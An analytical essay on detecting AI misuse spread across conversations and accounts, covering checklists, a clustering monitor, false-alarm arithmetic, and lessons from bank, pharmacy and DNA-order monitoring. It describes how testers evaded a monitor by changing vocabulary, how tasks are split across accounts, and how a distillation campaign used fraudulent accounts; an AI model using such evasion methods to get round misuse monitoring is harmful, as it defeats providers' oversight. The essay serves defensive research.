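Monitors told to judge an agent's actions don't always do so. Most of these monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did nothing wrong. A checklist should make this mistake less often, because a refusal doesn't supply any component of the harmful task.

The checklist's main weakness is that it leaves out refused requests. Someone who asks for an entire harmful project 20 times and is refused each time has an empty checklist, but a provider would surely want to know about it. A full checklist may also belong to a security professional whom a company has hired to test its defenses.

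Signs of danger can be spread over several conversations even when the user isn't collecting parts of a task. Someone who describes a grudge in one conversation and asks about a former colleague's daily routine in another may need nothing more from the chatbot to do harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these in later conversations to withhold details, calm the user or suggest help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only in cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may explore similar methods for biology and computer security.

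In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses increased by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so we can't tell how many dangerous responses remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. A mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it, though it does less harm if the summary only makes ChatGPT more careful than if it counts toward closing an account.

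Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent and capability as separate signals, so that a provider can adjust each one. For weapons, malware and fraud, a provider could sensibly use the checklist to choose which accounts to review and have the reviewer consider the user's stated purpose. For threats and self-harm, what the user says has to take priority.

### Projects that nobody has listed

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid the need for a list of known projects by grouping similar requests together. Their monitor works in four steps:

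1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector, and the program adds it to the groups of earlier requests that it most resembles, or starts a new group.
3. If the request looks fairly suspicious by itself, or a group has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, the program collects the most suspicious ones.
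4. A language model reads those together and decides whether they belong to one harmful task.

Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99 percent of traffic is delayed very little. A group can include requests from more than one account, which makes the method useful against people who use several accounts.

Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor on cyberattacks hidden in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and refused something in 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55 percent. With only 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent, at false-alarm rates of 2.35 to 3.09 percent. A real provider has to search through many more innocent users, and Brown and colleagues say the method helps with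 the problem but does not solve it.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that changing the vocabulary could split one task across several groups, so Brown and colleagues began comparing each request with a set of related groups instead of one. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt.

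### How long the memory should last

The testers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. A checklist whose entries never expire would probably have the same problem, because innocent people also acquire components over the years.

Suppose an innocent user has a 2 percent chance each month of obtaining any given component, independently of the others. The chance of having at least four of the five is about 1 in 17,500 after three months, 0.9 percent after a year, and 7.5 percent after two years. It rises because the user has had more time to obtain components, even though their habits haven't changed. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless conversations had little effect on any of their monitors' F1 scores, but these were general chats, which are less likely to contain components than, for example, a professional programmer's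 work.

Providers' current monitoring can cover too short a period to detect a harmful task spread over months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyze a rolling window of traffic. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, now an option for business customers, also looks for patterns across related interactions. It tells OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more. But OpenAI's standard abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain classifier results as well as conversations, last up to 30 days by default. If a user collects one component of a task each month, the logs would hold only one or two at a time.

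As with weekly counts, keeping the marks for longer than the conversations would close much of that gap. But storing "has obtained a component of a weapon" beside someone's name is more damaging than storing a number, and a reviewer cannot check whether the mark was right without the conversation. A provider could let marks for common components expire after a few months and keep only those for rare components of the most dangerous projects for a year or more.

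## Estimating false alarms and what they cost

In Isak and Dressman's test of the checklist, about 95 percent of its flags were correct. Attacks seem to have made up half of the test cases, but very few real users are attackers. If a provider ran the checklist on all its users, nearly all of the flags would probably be wrong, even if it misjudged attackers and ordinary users at the same rates as in the test.

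### From a test to a real service

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Among N accounts, b × N belong to misusers, and the system correctly flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N accounts are innocent, and the system wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

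The checklist's recall was 75 percent. Isak and Dressman call their test set balanced. If that means half of its cases were attacks, the checklist raised about 6 false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of about 3.6 percent.

If a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is misusing the service, the checklist would catch 750 of the 1,000 misusers. It would also flag about 357,000 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts, so roughly 1 flag in 480 would be right.

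The checklist flags 75 percent of misusers and 3.6 percent of innocent users. It is therefore 21 times as likely to flag a misuser, so a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 21. In the test, the odds were 1 to 1 before a flag and 21 to 1 after it. On the real service, they are 1 to 9,999 before a flag and only about 1 to 476 after it.

The table keeps recall at 75 percent and changes the other numbers:

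| Accounts monitored | Share misusing the service | False-alarm rate | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 750 | 357,000 | 1 in 480 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 750 | 1,000 | 3 in 7 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 1 or 2 | 714 | 1 in 480 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 3.6% | 75 | 711 | 1 in 10 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.01% | 75 | 2 | 75 in 77 |

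With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, a team of reviewers could read every flag, and almost half the flags would be right. But a provider usually has to raise the threshold to reach that rate, and so misses more misusers. If recall fell to 30 percent, the system would catch 300 misusers with the same 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 flag in 4 would be right.

Monitoring only a small service, such as a specialized tool for computer security work, reduces the number of flags. It improves precision only if misusers are more common there than elsewhere. If 1 in 200 users of the service is a misuser, about one flag in ten is a real case, even at the checklist's original error rate. The provider would still miss everyone who misused its other products. If the 100 misusers on the small service were among the 1,000 in the first example, the provider would catch 75 of the 1,000.

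Some innocent users are also more likely than others to set off false alarms. The best monitor in Azarafrooz's test flagged 3 of the 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks. If 1 percent of the 10 million accounts belong to security testers, toxicologists and others whose harmless work resembles misuse, a monitor that flagged the same share of them would raise about 21,000 false alarms, even if it never flagged anyone else. To keep its overall false alarm rate at 0.01 percent, the monitor could flag no more than 1 in 100 of these users.

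A false-alarm rate means little without a time period. Among 10 million innocent accounts, a system that flags 0.01 percent each week would flag about 0.5 percent in a year, or 52,000 accounts, if the weeks were independent. The running total with its threshold set at 5 would flag each innocent account about once every 930 weeks, which comes to nearly 11,000 false alarms a week across the same 10 million accounts.

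Research tests are far too small to confirm a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent. Six false alarms in 168 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 8 percent. Even if the checklist had raised no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 1.8 percent, because n cases without a false alarm rule out only rates above roughly 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Those cases would also have to resemble what a provider's customers actually do, whereas Isak and Dressman's harmless scenarios seem to mix ordinary chats with failed attack attempts.

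A provider can measure its own precision more easily, without knowing the base rate, by having people carefully review a few hundred randomly chosen flags and counting how many were right. This doesn't measure recall, because the sample leaves out misusers the system didn't flag.

### From alerts to investigations at banks

Banks have extensive experience with false alarms. Their software raises an alert when a transaction looks odd, and an analyst closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Investigators may use the report or ignore it.

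In 2017, nineteen large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of the trade group's members. That is about one report for every 25 alerts. The banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of their SARs. If that share held at all nineteen, law enforcement followed up on about 26,000 SARs, or one for every 625 alerts.

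These figures are only a rough guide to precision. One SAR can cover several alerts, and bank staff can report something that the software missed. A bank knows about a follow-up only if an investigator contacts it, and investigators can read SARs without doing so. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that authorized users and federal partners ran more than 63.9 million searches of the reports that banks and other businesses file. The trade group also has an interest in showing that the rules waste its members' money.

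Banks also try to concentrate on risky customers, with modest results. A group classed as high-risk can still have a low base rate. The nineteen banks had classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk", and a median of roughly 6 percent of these were the subject of a SAR in 2017. Law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent.

European banks flagged almost one million transactions in 2014, and investigators looked into only one in ten, according to a 2017 analysis by Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*. These figures don't give a false alarm rate, because some of the uninvestigated reports may have described real crimes that the police had no time for.

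The newest American figures are just as hard to interpret. Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division opened that year, 11.7 percent began with a report in FinCEN's database, while 88.6 percent had at least one such report about the main suspect. Reports therefore seem to help existing investigations much more often than they start new ones.

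Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues from these figures that the system does not work. He estimates from earlier years that the tax agency opened 2,631 investigations, and that about 275 of them began with a SAR. He compares those 275 with all 28.7 million reports, but 21.5 million of these are currency transaction reports, which banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000 even when nothing looks wrong. Counting only the 4.8 million SARs gives about 1 investigation per 17,500 reports. That rate is still very low, but it includes investigations by only one of the 464 agencies that can search the database.

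FinCEN also counts the SARs that named people the FBI was investigating. They total about 20,100 across the five FBI programs it lists, or 0.4 percent of a year's filings. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to the reports, though FinCEN does not say how often a report led the FBI to the suspect. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users, 91 percent of those who search the data said it was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. People who regularly search a database are also likely to value it.

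Currency transaction reports shouldn't be counted as false alarms, since nobody has claimed that the customer did anything suspicious. They are closer to a provider's stored logs. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement used only a small portion of them during the period it reviewed.

### Why banks report so much

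Part of the explanation is how officials judge banks. Greg Baer told the Senate in 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*) that examiners focus on things they can count, such as alerts and SARs, and do not know which reports helped to catch someone. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* similarly criticizes evaluators for looking at whether a report is clear and complete when the bank files it, before any investigator has tried to use it.

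Penalties also encourage banks to over-report. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, while a bank that files an unnecessary report loses little more than the time spent writing it. Treasury officials acknowledged in October 2025 that banks had felt obliged to report every borderline case, and that this had "flooded the system with noise", according to PYMNTS.

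Raising the threshold might not help much. Banks must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. If the government had doubled that threshold, banks would have filed only 21 percent fewer SARs in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO reported.

An AI provider could have the same incentives if a regulator punished it for each misuser it missed but never checked how many innocent people it flagged. Outsiders can learn very little from the number of accounts a provider flags or closes unless it also publishes a measure of how often those decisions were correct.

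### Where "90 to 95 percent" comes from

Articles about money laundering often say that 90 to 95 percent of bank alerts are false positives. Furst (2017) attributed the figure to the accounting firm PwC in a guest post for a software vendor, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, but did not explain how PwC had calculated it.

Researchers have borrowed similar numbers from one another. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) gives "over 90%" and cites a 2020 paper. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98 percent and cites a report from the same year. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites another work for its claim that false alarms "can" exceed 98 percent. The 90 to 95 percent figure traces back to PwC, and none of these works supports its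 figure with its own count.

The figure could still be roughly right. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the best count available, about 96 percent of alerts did not lead to a SAR. In a 2010 survey by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, fewer than 10 percent of alerts typically led to an investigation. EY (2018) interviewed banks in Europe and neighboring regions and found that the share of alerts that became SARs had not improved since 2014.

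People apply a false-positive rate of about 90 percent to different things. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives a rate of "more than 90 percent" for alerts, and adds that nobody acts on 80 to 90 percent of the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs). AML Intelligence quoted Mijs, the head of the European Banking Federation, as saying that 90 percent of SARs were false positives.

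| Source | What it counts | What counts as a success | Share without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | Alerts | The bank files a SAR | About 96% |
| ACAMS | Alerts | The bank investigates | More than 90% |
| McKinsey | Alerts | Not defined | More than 90% |
| Bank Policy Institute | SARs | Law enforcement follows up | About 96% (median) |
| Hürriyet Daily News, on Europol | Flagged transactions | Authorities investigate | About 90% |
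| AML Intelligence, quoting Mijs | SARs | Not defined | 90% |

These percentages are the share of flags that came to nothing, which is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate in the formula above. By the same measure, the checklist would score 99.8 percent on a service with 10 million accounts. That doesn't prove that banks' software is better, because a SAR requires only suspicion, while the checklist calculation assumes that somebody knows who is guilty. An analyst may close an alert on a careful money launderer, or file a SAR on an innocent restaurant owner who prefers cash.

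### When a false alarm blocks a medicine

Analysts close most bank alerts without the customer ever hearing about them, but when an order exceeds a drug distributor's threshold, the distributor holds it back.

The thresholds in the opioid settlement took effect in July 2022 and covered many drugs besides opioids. The Japan Times reported in April 2023 that they were flagging and sometimes blocking pharmacies' orders of Adderall, a treatment for ADHD, and Xanax, a treatment for anxiety. Independent pharmacists said they sometimes had to send patients to look for a pharmacy that had not reached its limit.

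The most troubling case is buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction but is itself an opioid, so distributors monitor it like the drugs that caused the epidemic. In December 2022, a new law removed the permission that doctors had needed to prescribe it and the cap on how many patients each could treat. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the distributors' trade group, warned of false alarms in *Expanding Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)*. As prescriptions rose, pharmacies might order more, and distributors' systems might then identify more of those orders as suspicious.

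The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* concludes that order thresholds are often too low for pharmacies to meet patients' needs. Distributors sometimes reject orders without explanation, and many pharmacists wrongly blame DEA or their state board. The task force of state pharmacy regulators, which met in September 2025, warned that a lapse in treatment for opioid addiction can be fatal.

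It also described what pharmacies may do to avoid a flag in the first place:

| What distributors look for | How pharmacies may respond |
|---|---|
| Many patients pay cash | Refuse cash for addiction medicine and insist on insurance |
| Controlled drugs make up a large share of orders | Make patients move all their prescriptions to the pharmacy, or order extra uncontrolled drugs |
| Patients live far away | Turn them away, even where few pharmacies remain open |
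| Orders for unusual formulations, including buprenorphine as the only ingredient | Switch patients to a combination product |

Some pharmacies may also decide not to stock the medicine. When a pharmacy turns a patient away for one of these reasons, the distributor has nothing to flag, so the patient is never counted among its false alarms. The extra orders of uncontrolled drugs also make the monitoring less accurate, because distributors use such orders to estimate a pharmacy's size.

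HDA responded that most distributors have a process for raising thresholds, that there are many legitimate reasons to raise them, and that pharmacies with a real need should work with their distributor. It added that a change requires supporting documents and "may take time to approve". That delay is manageable for a pharmacy planning to open an addiction clinic next year, but not for a patient who needs the next dose tomorrow. The task force found the process unclear and many distributors inflexible.

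In December 2025, the Drug Enforcement Administration referred the pharmacy boards to its 2023 letter asking distributors to check that their limits did not delay access to buprenorphine. But the agency has no role in revising the limits, and the settlement requires the three largest distributors to keep theirs.

The evidence shows that thresholds cause some patients to go without medicine, but not how often, because nobody in this dispute gives a number. The task force relied on what its participants knew, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025) mentions only reports that some pharmacies had become hesitant to order and dispense buprenorphine. The task force also saw a need for a platform where pharmacies could report orders that a threshold had blocked, which suggests that no good count exists.

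The task force's proposals would keep the flags but change what happens after them. It wants distributors to investigate and talk to the pharmacy before withholding buprenorphine. It also asks for a separate, faster review of requests for higher limits, and for an evaluation of whether to exempt the drug from suspicious order reports.

### A reviewer's minute or a customer's access

The 357,000 false alarms in the example would be tolerable if each took a reviewer one minute. That is about 6,000 hours of work, or three people for a year, although reviewers would also have glanced through the private conversations of 357,000 innocent people. At ten minutes per flag, the provider would need 30 reviewers for a year, and they would work about 80 hours for each misuser they found.

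Thorough investigations take much longer. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey which found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR they file, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. If each flag took 21 hours, the provider would need more than 3,700 people.

Software can filter out some of the false alarms. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* tested a second model that reads the alerts from a bank's existing rules and removes those that look false. On real banking data, it eliminated 80 percent of the false alarms and kept over 90 percent of the correct ones. The same improvement would cut the AI provider's 357,000 false alarms to about 71,000 while still flagging 675 misusers, so about 1 flag in 107 would be right. Reviewers would have much less work, but the flags would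 still be wrong far too often to justify closing accounts automatically. The gain might also be smaller, because the second model may wrongly flag the same security testers as the first.

According to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, one bank has been testing a model that scores some of its alerts from 1 to 100 and closes the lowest-scoring ones, which a dedicated team then evaluates. Without that check, the bank could not know how many criminals the model had let through.

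If the provider suspends accounts before reviewing them, false alarms lock out innocent customers. With 100 reviewers working eight hours a day at ten minutes per account, clearing the backlog would take about 75 working days, so some of these customers would lose access for 15 weeks. Bank customers already face a similar problem. Retail Banker International describes frozen accounts and blocked payments after unusual but lawful transactions.

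A simple inequality shows how accurate a system has to be before a provider acts on its flags without review. Let p be the precision, B the harm that the provider prevents by stopping a misuser, and C the harm it does by cutting off an innocent customer. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If only 1 flag in 480 is correct, B must be almost 480 times as large as C. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent and the same recall, B only has to be about a third larger than C.

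The inequality compares suspension only with doing nothing, so it can seem to justify suspending everyone the system flags when B is much larger than C. For a user who is trying to build a biological weapon, B could easily be thousands of times C. But if a reviewer can read the account within an hour, the provider can prevent most of the harm and spare nearly all the innocent users from suspension. Suspending first makes sense mainly when the danger is extreme and immediate, and even then the provider could block the dangerous subject and leave the rest of the account working.

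C is also larger when other people depend on the account. A blocked order affects a pharmacy's patients, and suspending a business account could cut off every customer of a company that built its product on the model. Like a pharmacy, such a company has reason to avoid flags, so it might refuse all questions about computer security or drug doses to protect its access. The AI provider would never see the people it turned away.

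## Dealing with split orders and multiple accounts

The calculations so far assume that each person has one account and each account belongs to one person. But a misuser can divide a task among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below every threshold. Pharmacies, banks, drug distributors and DNA firms have had customers who did something similar, and they have tried different remedies.

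### Cold medicine and the shared logbook

American police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004, including dumpsites and seized equipment, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). Many states responded by limiting how much pseudoephedrine each person could buy, and Congress did the same in 2006. Tennessee's limits were 3.6 grams at a time and 9 grams a month, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production*.

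A paper logbook records only one store's sales, so a pharmacist cannot use it to enforce a monthly limit on someone who also shops elsewhere. States therefore began to join the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic log that the medicine's manufacturers pay for. It links sales across all participating stores and states, and prompts the clerk to stop a sale that would take the buyer over the limit.

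In 2011, stores in the 11 participating states made about 15.5 million sales, and the system blocked another 435,000, or one for every 36 that went through. In the first seven months of 2012, with 17 states taking part, it blocked about 500,000. These numbers show that the log enforced the limit, but they don't measure how many of the blocked buyers were supplying a lab. Some may have been buying for a family with colds, and the system also blocks buyers for other reasons, such as being too young.

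Lab operators adapted by recruiting groups of buyers who each stayed under the limit, a practice known as smurfing. The recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly, and a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Each recruit looked like an ordinary customer in the log. GAO found that lab incidents kept rising in the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest.

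Some groups also used false documents. In Tennessee, a ring of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams, and the system blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people buying the maximum of 9 grams a month could have bought 648 grams in that time under their own names. If there were only eight of them, the false IDs got them very little extra medicine. The IDs probably served mainly to hide the buying, since the group didn't have to buy the maximum under any one name month after month.

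Police in Indiana and Tennessee raised a different objection to NPLEx. Their earlier systems let buyers exceed the limit and recorded the excess purchases, which gave officers a list of suspects and grounds for a search warrant. Once NPLEx blocked those sales, the same people were harder to identify. The log could still help when police already had a name. A Tennessee task force set the system to send an email whenever a particular suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and one of those emails led officers to a sale to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

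Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead. A doctor then had to approve the medicine, so the control depended less on adding up purchases correctly.

### Cash deposits and the crime of structuring

A bank customer can try to avoid a currency transaction report by splitting cash into several deposits of $10,000 or less. Banks must add up cash transactions on the same business day if they know that one person is behind them, but this rule does not cover deposits on different days or at different banks.

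Congress dealt with the rest by making the splitting itself a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code forbids breaking up transactions, at one bank or several, to evade the reporting requirement. Lawyers call this structuring, and it carries up to five years in prison, or ten in more serious cases. Prosecutors must show that the customer split the money to evade the requirement, but not that the money came from a crime.

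This makes the bank's job easier, because an analyst who sees a run of deposits just below $10,000 can report the pattern without knowing where the cash came from. However, a storekeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises might make the same deposits with no thought of the reporting rule. Other people have illegally split deposits of honestly earned money to avoid paperwork. Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the tax agency can seize money over structuring only if it has grounds to think that the money came from an illegal source or that the customer was hiding another crime.

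### Pharmacies with several distributors

Suppose again that distributors flag any pharmacy of a certain size that orders more than 6,000 oxycodone tablets a month. A pharmacy that orders 4,000 from each of four distributors would receive 16,000, and none of the four would flag it.

DEA could have added up the orders, because manufacturers and distributors report their sales of many controlled drugs to its ARCOS database. The distributors could not see each other's figures. In February 2018, DEA gave more than 1,500 registered firms a tool that showed how many competitors had sold a particular drug to a prospective customer in the last six months (DEA, 2018). In the example, each distributor would have learned that the pharmacy had three other suppliers, but not whether they had sold it 12,000 tablets in total or a few hundred.

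A law passed later that year led to a better version of the tool, which DEA (2019) said would also show how much each unnamed supplier had sold. The agency was still teaching firms to use it in November 2025, according to a pharmacists' association notice, NCPA's *Register for DEA's free ARCOS virtual seminar* (2025). DEA's training slides, *ARCOS and SORs VDAT*, describe it as a way to research potential customers before supplying them. A distributor that used it only at that stage would not see suppliers that a pharmacy added later.

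The opioid settlement, the *Final Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022), went further by requiring McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen to pay for a clearinghouse that pools their records and is run by an independent contractor. Together they owe $7.5 million a year for the first two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, a total of $39 million. Each must give the clearinghouse its sales data for controlled and uncontrolled drugs and the names of customers it has dropped or refused over concerns about controlled drugs.

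The clearinghouse may show a distributor the total that a pharmacy has ordered from all participants, but not what any one competitor sold. State authorities can search the data without limit. If one distributor drops a pharmacy for suspected diversion, any other distributor from which the pharmacy orders only controlled drugs must consider dropping it too. A distributor that keeps the pharmacy as a customer must record why.

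In a later phase, the clearinghouse could set thresholds itself and decide how to divide a pharmacy's orders among its suppliers when the total is too high. This would address split orders most directly, but any of the three companies can opt out. The data also have gaps because other distributors did not sign the agreement. State attorneys general promised to seek the participation of pharmacy chains and other distributors in future settlements.

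It is unclear whether the clearinghouse is working. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) scheduled data collection to start in November 2023 and the last phase, tentatively, in November 2025. But in July 2026, the National Opioid Settlement website still said that the distributors "will create" the clearinghouse, and in August, McKesson's website still said that it "will be used" to collect and analyze data. Companies and official bodies often leave old text on their websites, so this is weak evidence that the project is late and no evidence that it has failed.

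Pooling can also make honest customers more cautious. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy reported that pharmacists often feel constrained from ordering controlled drugs from more than one distributor, although DEA told the association's task force that no rule forbids this for buprenorphine. A pharmacy whose usual distributor has blocked an order may need a second one to treat its patients, but its orders would look much like those of a pharmacy trying to get around a threshold.

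### DNA orders that no single firm could judge

MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested whether DNA firms would notice a split order. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 firms. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym, lied about their employer, and had never worked on influenza. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that 36 of the firms shipped DNA, enough in total to make the virus three times over.

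The test exposed two weaknesses. Better customer checks might have uncovered the pseudonym and the false employer, even at a firm that received only one order. But no firm could have known from its own records that other firms were supplying the remaining fragments.

The US rules have since become stricter for some buyers. On November 5, 2026, the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that the standards agency in charge would get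 enough money to do the work in time.

The policy doesn't cover other buyers or machines that laboratories already own. Esvelt welcomed it but warned that someone could still split an order among suppliers, particularly because the policy requires screening only for sequences of 50 base pairs or more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should extend the rules to all buyers, and says the text of such a law already exists.

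Even a law that covered everyone would not reveal a split order if each supplier checked only its own sales. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends expanding the industry that screens orders on behalf of DNA firms. A company that screened for many firms could in principle recognize fragments that belong together, if its clients let it compare their orders.

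### What each remedy can reach

None of these sellers could have found the total in its own records, whatever thresholds it set. Pooling records solves the problem when one person buys from many sellers under one name, and identity checks make it harder for one person to use many names. Neither does much against a group of real people with real documents, which is how smurfing continued despite both measures. A penalty for splitting can deter those people, but investigators still have to find them.

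These problems are harder for an AI provider than for a pharmacy. A pharmacy asks each buyer for photo identification, but a chatbot user may need only an email address to open another account. A pharmacy can also add up the grams of pseudoephedrine a person buys, while the parts of a harmful task may seem unrelated until someone puts them together.

### How providers link accounts

Providers look for things that accounts have in common. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation:

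| What the accounts share | Why it suggests one user or group | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One person or organization is paying for all of them | A parent pays for three children, or an employer for its staff |
| Device | The same computer signs in to each account | A family or a library shares the computer |
| Network address | The traffic comes from the same place | An office, a dormitory or a privacy service sends everyone's traffic through one address |
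| Timing | The accounts start, stop or change tasks together | Coworkers keep the same hours, or students have the same deadline |
| Similar requests | Someone is sending variations of one prompt | Many people copied a popular prompt from a website |

Combining several of these signals makes a link between accounts more convincing, but less so than if the signals were independent. Twenty people may share a payment method, a network address and working hours because they work in the same office. A system that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident that the 20 accounts belonged to one person.

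Comparing every pair of accounts can also produce many false links. Ten million accounts make about 50 trillion pairs. Even if unrelated accounts matched by chance only once in a billion pairs, the provider would wrongly link about 50,000 pairs.

Wrongly linking accounts can make innocent people look dangerous. In the earlier example of a five-component checklist, an innocent user had about a 1 in 17,500 chance of a false alarm after three months. If the provider mistakes ten such users for one person and merges their checklists, the chance that it flags the group rises to about 1 in 7, even though none of them has changed their behavior.

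A missed link can instead hide misuse. If someone obtains the five components through five accounts and the provider fails to connect them, each account's checklist has only one mark and the system never raises a flag. Linking accounts on less evidence would catch more of these users, but it would also mistake more families and offices for a single user. A provider could reduce the damage by using weak links only to decide which accounts to review together and requiring much stronger evidence before closing one account for what another has done.

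Some accounts cannot be reliably linked to each other. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring requests alone cannot both stop tasks split across such accounts and keep wrongful blocks low.

### The accounts that copied Claude

The largest published example of linking accounts concerns distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

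| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

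That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without doing anything wrong. Each prompt also looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious because hundreds of accounts, acting together, sent tens of thousands of variations of such prompts, and all of them sought to draw out one particular skill.

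Much of the traffic came through services that resell access to AI models. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account, which made it harder to recognize as a single operation.

This is good evidence that a provider can link accounts when an operation is very large and repetitive. It is much weaker evidence that a provider can link the accounts of someone who divides a five-part task among five of them, because five dissimilar requests leave few patterns to find. Brown and colleagues' monitor, which groups similar requests from different accounts, is closer to what a provider would need in that case, but they tested it only on simulated traffic.

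Anthropic's account is also limited because it is an accusation against competitors. Anthropic says it identified each competitor with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. It does not publish the underlying records or say how many accounts it linked by mistake. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

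Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Blocking each account as soon as it looks suspicious limits the harm it can do, but leaving some accounts open for a while may reveal the rest of the group. Police faced a similar tradeoff with pseudoephedrine sales. The delay is easier to justify when the accounts are copying a model's answers than when they are seeking help with a weapon.

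### Verifying who the users are

If every account had to belong to a verified person, a user would need false documents or accomplices to split a task across accounts. Some providers have moved partway toward this. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters had used most.

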